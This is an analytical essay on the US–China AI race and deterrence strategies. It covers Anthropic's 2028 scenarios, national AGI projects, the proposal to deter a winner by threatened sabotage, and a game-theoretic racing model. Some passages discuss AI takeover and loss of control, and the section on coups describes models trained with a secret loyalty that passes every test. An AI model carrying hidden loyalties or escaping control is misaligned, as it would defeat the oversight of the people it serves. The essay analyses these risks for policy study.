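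There is far less evidence about whether a lead in AI capability would give a state power over its rivals. A faster research programme at Anthropic doesn't show that a state could disable a rival's nuclear arsenal, or build robots faster than the rival could respond. This is the weakest part of the argument, and better measurements of AI research won't settle it.

Finally, the leading state has to control its own AI. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control and of war as high in an American project to dominate AI. Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that a small group was unlikely to dominate the world, but according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now thinks that AIs themselves could take over within 6 to 12 months. The AI 2027 team shares the worry about control and has since proposed a verified American–Chinese slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*. If they are right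 about control, a government that skips safety work to protect a three-month lead could win the race and then lose all its power to its own AI.

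## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 and the argument over which government leads

If a lead in AI can turn into power, it matters which government leads. The fullest recent case for an American lead is *2028* (2026), a policy paper that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in May. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with Chinese developers, has accused three of them of copying its models, and wants the US government to take measures that would hurt them. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a $30 trillion market. These interests are a good reason to check Anthropic's premises carefully, but they don't make the premises false.

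### What Anthropic argues

Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch, censor and arrest others, which limits how much they can repress. Anthropic fears that AI will remove this limit. Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control ethnic minorities in Xinjiang, and better models would make such systems cheaper and more pervasive.

Anthropic also expects AI to shift the military balance, because a government could deploy a new capability "in weeks, not years". Its main example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. With access to the model, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government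 could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

The third part of the argument is about safety. In a close race, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A wide American lead would relieve that pressure and give Washington more influence over safety in China.

Anthropic describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation, and American models are 12–24 months ahead with a growing lead. In the other, it has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI to much of the world.

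The neck-and-neck scenario is close to the present situation, since the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. In that scenario, the United States suffers mostly because China adopts AI faster. This is in tension with Anthropic's view that having the most capable models matters more than domestic adoption, global sales or political stability.

Anthropic expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" rather than a race with a finish line. This is more believable than the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins everything. But it makes the 2028 deadline less convincing, because a country that was behind then could still catch up. Anthropic answers that AI increasingly helps to build its successors, so an advantage in compute should grow into a lasting advantage in algorithms.

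Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, objects in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that many futures besides these two are possible. The American start-up Perplexity, for instance, offers its subscribers a Chinese model, which doesn't fit a world divided into democratic and authoritarian AI.

### Aschenbrenner's stronger claim

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case two years earlier in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness* (2024), but claimed much more. He expects superintelligence to give its owner "complete dominance". Anthropic's argument doesn't depend on this, and would still have some force if AI merely made China's police and hackers more effective.

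Aschenbrenner compares the effect to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, a two-year lead would be worth at least 20 years of ordinary progress, about the gap in the Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent too, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. These are guesses about weapons that nobody has built, though he may be right eventually.

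His forecast about chips has done badly so far. He thought China could probably make enough with its existing manufacturing process, and that electricity would limit the largest data centres more than chips would. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is only about 4% of Nvidia's. His warning that China could steal American algorithms has held up better, because American developers protect them poorly.

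Aschenbrenner considers an early safety treaty fanciful because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He would rather wait until the United States is clearly going to win, then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference. As under the Baruch Plan, the weaker state would have to accept restrictions while the stronger one kept its weapon, and the weaker state would have no way to enforce the promise.

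### Whether a 12–24 month lead is attainable

Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If compute were all that mattered and kept growing at its recent pace, that advantage would amount to a lead of about 20 months, well within Anthropic's range.

But the same calculation predicts a 17-month lead from the present sevenfold advantage, and the measured gap is far smaller. More chips alone would probably not produce the lead Anthropic wants. The United States would also have to stop most of the copying, smuggling and remote access that help Chinese developers keep up. Anthropic recommends this, but American companies publish some of their methods and sell access to their models to millions of people, so much will leak whatever the government does. A lead of 12 months looks possible by 2028,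 but 24 months looks optimistic unless American companies keep their best models private.

### Whether the lead would limit repression and military power

An American lead would do less to limit repression inside China than Anthropic implies. A government doesn't need the world's best model to monitor its citizens. If a model good enough for automated surveillance appeared in the United States in 2028, Chinese developers would have an equivalent by 2029 or 2030, even in Anthropic's favourable scenario. The lead would delay automated repression in China by a year or two but wouldn't prevent it.

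It might have more effect on other countries, by keeping them from buying Chinese systems. Ding doubts this would change much politically. He compares the fear of exported authoritarianism with the old American hope that the internet would spread democracy, and quotes two internet scholars who think Chinese infrastructure is unlikely to increase repression by governments that weren't already inclined to it. Anthropic replies, in effect, that autocrats have already used Chinese technology to stifle dissent. Both could be true if the technology mainly strengthens governments that are already repressive.

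Ding's historical evidence on military power is strong. He found that armies took decades to benefit from electricity, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. He also disputes that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds in forthcoming research that China lags well behind in sharing technology and facilities between civilian industry and the military.

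Ding is less convincing about the pace of AI. He jokes that AGI is always two years away, but METR's estimate that Anthropic's research was moving twice as fast by October 2026 is evidence that the pace has changed. Cyberattacks are an exception to the slow spread of technology. Ding grants that Chinese rules might make a company tell the government about vulnerabilities its model finds, though he thinks AI may help defenders as much as attackers. So Anthropic's "weeks, not years" is plausible for hacking but much less plausible for the rest of warfare.

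### Whether the Chinese government is racing towards superintelligence

The best documentary evidence is China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. According to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), the plan mentions AI 30 times and concentrates on putting it to productive use, first by building up domestic chips and compute and then by applying AI to raise productivity across industries. The plan does include an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation Qian gives in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. This wording is cautious for a country in a race, and the Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", which needn't carry all the connotations of AGI in English.

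Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", while MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) emphasises the plan's pledge to use "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields. These summaries are compatible, because Beijing can want to lead in AI without making superintelligence the goal. The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises what the Chinese military calls "intelligentised" warfare, so Anthropic's worry about military use has some support in official policy.

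The strongest critics of the idea that the US and China are racing to AGI are Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. They argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers didn't expect AGI soon, and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. In their view, the real race is between American companies, which use fear of a race with China to argue against regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a similar account of American lobbying, but Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind it, so it isn't independent support.

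CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagrees. It argues that China is pursuing AGI with state backing while also spreading AI through its economy, and that its approaches to AGI include large language models, systems modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely path to AGI. If they are right, some of what looks like ordinary industrial policy, such as support for robots, is also AGI research.

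Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes most Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, adoption and physical products, and names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions who talk about AGI. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese developers tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, so its ambitions are harder to separate from the government's.

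This may be changing. In November 2026, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reported that the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. The journal didn't call for a slowdown, and its warning isn't necessarily government policy, but somebody senior in Beijing has at least begun to think about superintelligence.

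The Chinese government seems to be pushing AI into its economy and army while some Chinese companies pursue AGI. There is no good evidence of a crash programme for superintelligence, though the Manhattan Project's experience with Germany shows how hard it is to rule out a secret one. This counts heavily against Aschenbrenner's argument, which assumes that China would eventually make an all-out effort. It weakens Anthropic's argument less, because the neck-and-neck scenario mainly requires China to follow closely and adopt AI quickly, and nearly everyone agrees that Beijing wants quick adoption.

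### Beijing's stated position

The Chinese government says publicly that countries should work together on AI and that the United States is turning it into a contest. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". The foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly and called distillation a common practice. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", and its article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) argues that no winner could escape the risks of AI.

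These statements serve China's interests, since China is short of chips and would gain from an end to chip controls. They still raise a fair question, which Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put to the Associated Press: if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it compute, what would that cooperation look like? Anthropic expects China to cooperate more when it is far behind. China might do so if it has no better option, but it could also conclude that safety talks are a way to keep it behind.

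Some Chinese researchers fear that Anthropic will control the most advanced AI, just as Anthropic fears that their government will. According to Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote that he especially didn't want Anthropic to have that control. He also wrote that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", since other companies would make his skills obsolete even if he stopped.

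### Whether a wide lead would make AI safer

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it for safety, as Aschenbrenner makes clear. He imagines delaying by six months in the middle of a takeoff, or moving much of the available compute to safety research, and he thinks having a two-year lead rather than a two-month one "could easily make all the difference". In Anthropic's favourable scenario, however, the American lead is still growing in 2028. Anthropic mentions "breathing room" to set rules, but doesn't say how long anyone would pause or who would decide.

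American companies would also still be competing with one another, so each would have a reason to hurry. Four months after the paper, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Amodei still wanted to keep the chip controls. His position is more complete than the paper's because he acknowledges that being ahead of China doesn't by itself make companies careful.

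### The case for and against one national project

One way to use a national lead to gain time for safety is to merge the leading AI companies into a single project, with or without government ownership. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined this idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024).

A merger would end the race between Western companies, at least at the frontier, and pool their chips. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, a project merging the five developers with the most compute would have at most three to five times as much as OpenAI alone. If only compute mattered, that would add 10 to 14 months to OpenAI's lead over a foreign rival. The government might also protect one project better than it could protect five.

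But a national project could convince China that it needs one too, which would replace a race between companies with a more dangerous one between governments. The project would be an obvious target for spies, and a single theft would give them everything. Hadshar and Davidson think the overall effect on racing and security is unclear. They worry more that a merger would remove the rival companies that now limit one another's power, so they tentatively conclude that it would do more harm than good.

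Barnett and Scher, who are far more worried about losing control of AI, reach a similar judgement. They think an American national project would be better able to impose safeguards and keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and they rate its risk of misuse as low, compared with high under today's light regulation. But they also think it would raise the risk of lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high and leave the risk of losing control high.

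### How a democratic winner could abuse its power

Aschenbrenner's account of how AI could make a dictatorship permanent applies to any government. Obedient robots could replace the soldiers and police who might otherwise refuse orders, so a ruler would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular uprising. An elected leader could use the same robots to rule without elections.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar develop this point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs many people to cooperate, and their refusal is an important protection. The report describes three ways to get around this protection. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is openly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company could train models with a secret loyalty that passes every test, and the models could act on it after the army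 has installed them. Or a few insiders could keep the best models to themselves and use the models' superhuman skill at hacking, strategy and persuasion to gain power gradually.

A race with China makes each of these easier, because it gives leaders a respectable reason to move quickly, keep secrets and put AI into the armed forces. In the clearest recent warning, the government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute also supports the usual defence of democracies, since Anthropic sued and won. That protection depends on judges whom the government obeys and companies able to refuse its demands, and both would be weaker inside a secret national project.

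Forethought proposes testing models for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the best systems, and buying military AI from more than one supplier. These measures seem worth taking whoever is ahead, but they could also backfire. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, under *AI-enabled coups*, one reader suggested that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies to supervise AI developers and race China even harder.

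A democratic winner could also abuse its power abroad while remaining a democracy at home. Foreigners don't vote in American elections, and American courts would do little to protect a country that the US government decided to coerce. Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would depend on American restraint for as long as the advantage lasted.

The Chinese government would start much closer to the outcome people fear than the United States would, because it already censors its citizens and has no elections that could remove it. The United States would first have to lose protections it still has. But the risk of American abuse grows with the size of the American lead, so a lead large enough to dominate would need much stronger safeguards than a lead of a few months.

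### If nobody can control the AI

All of these arguments assume that the winner controls the AI it has built. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions this assumption. If AI becomes so powerful that factories, alliances and armies no longer matter, it may also be too powerful for the United States to control. Amodei himself warned in September that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months unless researchers slowed down.

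Experts differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10% and says the company doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, estimates about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill us all. Barnett and Scher think losing control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

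A made-up example shows how much these numbers matter. Suppose a future in which the United States leads and keeps control of its AI is worth 100 points, one in which China does so is worth 40, and one in which nobody has control is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of losing control, an American lead is worth 60 × (1 − *p*) points more than a Chinese one. Suppose also that racing harder would raise the chance of an American lead from 60% to 80% but would increase *p*. The last column shows how much *p* could rise before racing harder did more harm than good.

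| Chance of losing control without racing harder | Advantage of an American lead (points) | Extra risk worth accepting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 12 |
| 50% | 30 | 7 |
| 90% | 6 | 1 |

Someone who shares Irving's estimate should therefore accept only about half as much extra risk as someone whose estimate is 10%. At 90%, almost any extra risk is too much, and it hardly matters who wins. Possible abuse by the American winner further reduces the advantage of an American lead. If there were a one-in-four chance that an American lead turned out no better than a Chinese one, the 60-point difference would fall to 45, before accounting for the risk of losing control.

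The example treats both countries as equally likely to lose control, which Anthropic would dispute. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. If the chance of losing control were 50% under American leadership and 70% under Chinese leadership, even someone who liked both governments equally should prefer an American lead. If a wide lead also made the leader more careful, widening it would reduce both dangers.

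Whether a longer American lead reduces the risk of losing control of AI depends partly on how the United States gains it. Slowing China down, for example with chip controls, gives American developers more time without requiring them to take more risks. Speeding up American research uses that time for new capabilities when safety work needs it most. Someone who thinks that losing control is likely could therefore support keeping advanced chips from China while opposing an American rush to superintelligence. Barnett and Scher believe that even a careful leader would probably fail, so they don't think a longer lead is enough and want every country to stop development.

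## The proposal to deter a single winner by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power would stand by while a rival gained dominance through AI. Most advocates of an American lead, by contrast, assume that China would let the United States pull away. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They expect rivals to disable any project that comes close to giving one state dominance, making such projects unsafe for any state to attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War idea that neither side will launch nuclear weapons if both would be destroyed.

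### How the threat should lead to restraint

A rival first has to detect the project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that this is fairly easy at present. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground, and most developers have poor security.

The rival then has to judge whether the project is near success. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own. As in the AI 2027 scenario, a state a few months behind could suddenly face an enormous gap in capability, and it couldn't trust the leader's promises not to exploit that gap. It would also have to worry about the leader losing control of the AI.

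The rival then threatens to sabotage the leader's project. It could start with covert interference, which gives the leader a chance to back down, and escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes and wider hostilities. If the leader believes the threat, it holds back because it expects to lose the project before it succeeds. The rival faces the same threat and holds back too.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers are already close to this situation but that keeping it stable takes work. They say governments should tell each other what would provoke them, build data centres far from cities, and avoid fortifying those centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Inspections could later replace some of the spying.

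Readers have disagreed about whether the proposal is a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats it as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post introducing the paper, Hendrycks wrote that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote of states *threatening* sabotage, an important difference because a threat that works does not have to be carried out. The paper itself denies advocating attacks.

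### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. Another, nonproliferation, means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, who might use it for hacking or to make biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse. The United States and China could both want this even if they agreed on nothing else.

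Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. It includes making more advanced chips in the United States, in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

These aims partly conflict with deterrence. Good security keeps a model away from criminals, but it also makes the project harder for a rival state to watch or disrupt. A company might aim for security that stops criminals but not the Chinese government, though it would be strange for the US government to ask for that. Making chips domestically also makes sabotage harder, because the fragile chip supply chain is one of the reasons Hendrycks and Khoja give for why sabotage is feasible.

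Under the strategy, each government would also compete hard in AI without seeking dominance. This is coherent only if everyone can tell the two apart. That is difficult because a company that trains a better programming model to sell to businesses also gets a model that is better at AI research, even if that was not its aim.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective and conclude that AI clearly meets none of them. The table covers the three most important conditions and the time available to respond.

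| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI takes over research by degrees |
| Visibility | Governments can see missiles coming | Data centres are visible, but what they are being used for may not be |
| Surviving retaliation | Enough weapons survive a first strike to hit back | The rival must act before the leader has superintelligence, and may be unable to afterwards |
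| Time to respond | Very short, but governments plan the response in advance | Anything from days to years, depending on the speed of takeoff |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. A state that sabotages a project before it succeeds doesn't need weapons that can survive an attack by superintelligence, and it matters little whether the victim can prove who did it. They add that MAIM only has to work for some years, until governments can set up something more stable.

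They are right about retaliation, but pre-emption makes the other conditions harder to meet. A government that pre-empts is acting on a forecast about somebody else's research, not on the knowledge that it has been attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond, whereas the United States and China both have them.

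### Whether a rival could tell when to act

Critics worry most about the red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describes a "salami slicing" problem in *Refining MAIM* (2025). If a developer hands over its research to AI a little at a time, no single step seems to justify an attack. By the time the research is fully automated, it may be too late to respond.

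Events since then support this criticism. Even with inside access, METR could give only a wide range for how much Anthropic's research had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would presumably know less, and would still have to decide whether to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a developer could cross a vague line in AI research unintentionally, just by improving its products, whereas an attack on a power grid is deliberate.

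They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to react. MIRI thinks it could happen too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. A slower takeoff makes MAIM more workable but also makes a short lead less dangerous, so the threat of sabotage is least reliable when a rival most needs it.

Counting chips would not be enough to track a rival's AI progress. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) points out that progress also comes from new algorithms, which do not show up in satellite images. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Work spread over many laboratories and sites would be even harder to track. A false alarm could also start a war, for instance if American analysts mistook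 chips meant for a national cloud service for part of a superintelligence project.

Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that analysts notice 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. They would raise an alarm in 14% of years, and about two-thirds of those alarms would be false.

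Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, since a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without inspections. It would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. Both are easier to detect, but a line there would also stop a lot of harmless AI.

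### Whether sabotage would be enough

Sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Developers can restore earlier versions of a model and rebuild data centres. In the tabletop exercises the MIRI author has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but never stopped them.

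However, a delay might be all the follower needs. A three-month delay would erase a three-month lead. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a model could also count as sabotage, because it narrows the gap. For a follower close behind, theft is probably the better choice, since it destroys nothing and is less likely to start a war.

The prospect of sabotage may not stop the leader from trying. Three RAND researchers, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by losing it to an attack. If a project costs $500 billion, has a 5% chance of escaping sabotage, and risks no penalty beyond the money, a state that values dominance at more than $10 trillion still gains on average by trying. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project.

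Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop the leader. The leader might choose less alarming methods, or spend money protecting its data centres that would otherwise have gone to research. If it fortified them and refused all negotiation, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using the threat to slow a race, but slowing a bid for dominance is a much weaker result than deterring one.

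### Escalation and the pressure to strike early

The leader can also threaten the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which allowed for a nuclear response to some cyberattacks. Chinese leaders might decide to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. In RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three researchers says the basic threat of sabotage "just isn't credible", because neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons.

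*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent, and that this would be dangerously unstable.

Another danger, described by Arnold, is a spiral in which a government expects to be attacked because its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it attacks first. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge such dangers and add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. But they blame the race rather than MAIM. They argue that without agreed steps and regular communication, frightened governments would do the same things with less warning.

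The fear would exist without the proposal, as its proponents say. But the proposal also asks governments to keep their projects vulnerable and to prepare ways of attacking one another's, which makes an early attack easier. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach and proposes making the American AI industry more resilient. An attack that achieves little is less tempting. But a rival that can't slow the leader down by limited means may give up or choose a larger war, and nobody knows which it would do.

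### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, turn the case for racing against itself. They take over two assumptions from people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argue, racing is extremely dangerous even for the leader. (Katzke also contributed to the draft of *Superintelligence Strategy*, so the similar reasoning in the two papers isn't independent support.)

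A rival that understood what was coming would have good reason to attack. The leader could avoid this in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- The rival might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the leader has no need to race it.
- The leader might hide its progress, but the data centres, energy use and supply chains would probably give it away.
- The rival might think it could still win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety work.

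Securing the research against spies creates a similar dilemma, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing it has more reason to use force.

A leader that avoided war would still have to control its AI. To gain a decisive advantage over a close rival, it would need its AI to improve extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. If the leader did keep control, the few people in charge of an AI that could defeat any foreign army could also use it to overpower their own country's institutions.

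Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with points. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap these last two numbers, but the text makes the order clear.)

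If *q* is the chance that the other state holds back, then holding back is worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one-ninth. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

But the 11% depends entirely on the points assigned to each outcome. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, no amount of trust would be enough, and the race would be a prisoner's dilemma after all. Aschenbrenner, who thinks the United States could probably win and use its power well, might score the outcomes that way. A president who expected to control the AI personally and didn't see concentrated power as a drawback might do the same.

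The argument is therefore most persuasive to someone who takes both war and loss of control seriously. It doesn't apply to a government that wants better AI than its rivals but doesn't expect dominance, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That looks doubtful, because the companies closest to building superintelligence also sell AI to millions of customers.

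### If rivals would rather fight than lose

If rivals are willing to fight the leader, a single winner becomes less likely and war becomes more likely. How willing they are depends on what they believe about the lead. Suppose a follower thinks it has a 50% chance of ending up under the leader's domination, and that an attack would cut this to 20% but carry a 10% risk of nuclear war. The attack makes sense if domination would be at least a third as bad as nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war were 40%, the attack would make sense only if domination were worse than nuclear war.

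If the follower instead thought the chance of domination was 10%, and that an attack would cut it to 4%, even a 10% risk of nuclear war would be too high unless domination were the worse outcome. Doubts about whether AI can really give one state dominance therefore help to keep the peace. They could also let a leader achieve dominance if its rivals realised too late that their doubts were mistaken.

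Some evidence suggests that states behind in the race would fight. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about racing to advanced AI in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions, and real governments have been more cautious. During the four years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union chose to build its own bomb rather than attack.

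*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. The American lead depends on chips made in Taiwan, so a Chinese government that feared losing the race would have one more reason to act there.

The danger of attack also complicates the case for a wide American lead. A country three months behind can hope to catch up or steal what it needs, but one that is two years behind at the start of a takeoff might see force as its only remaining option. If Beijing came to believe that the lead Anthropic wants was decisive, Chinese attacks might disrupt the safety work that the extra time was meant to allow.

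## A simple model of racing, and experiments with people and language models

Much of the worry about AI races depends on how far a developer will cut corners on safety when a rival is close. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this. Later researchers have extended the model and partly corrected it, and experimenters have paid people to play a race game based on the same trade-off between speed and safety.

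### The rules of the model

Several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safety level of 0.7 therefore means a 30% chance of disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect this chance.

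Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it dislikes a rival's victory. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The earlier made-up example, in which an American lead was worth 100 points, a Chinese lead 40 and loss of control 0, implies an American enmity of 0.6. The model leaves out anyone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

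Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so when *μ* is large, capability usually matters more than recklessness.

### How two teams choose their level of safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither team could do better by changing only its own choice.

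If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it on average. Or it can win by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth just under *s* − Δ. Winning is the better option only if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can take complete precautions. If Δ is smaller, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*. The follower chooses a safety level of (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, which is just low enough that the leader would lose if it took any more care.

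Suppose complete precautions take a year, so a three-month lead is a Δ of 0.25. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader spends six months on safety, the follower spends three, and the leader narrowly wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. If the leader tried to spend nine months on safety, the follower could win by spending just under six. That would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.375 for accepting defeat.

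| Lead | Disaster at enmity 0.25 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 67% | 83% | 92% |
| 3 months | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 6 months | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. At maximum enmity the follower takes no precautions, so the leader can spend only as much time on safety as its lead allows, as in the earlier example of a leader that pauses alone. With less enmity the follower also takes some precautions, so the leader can spend longer than that on safety.

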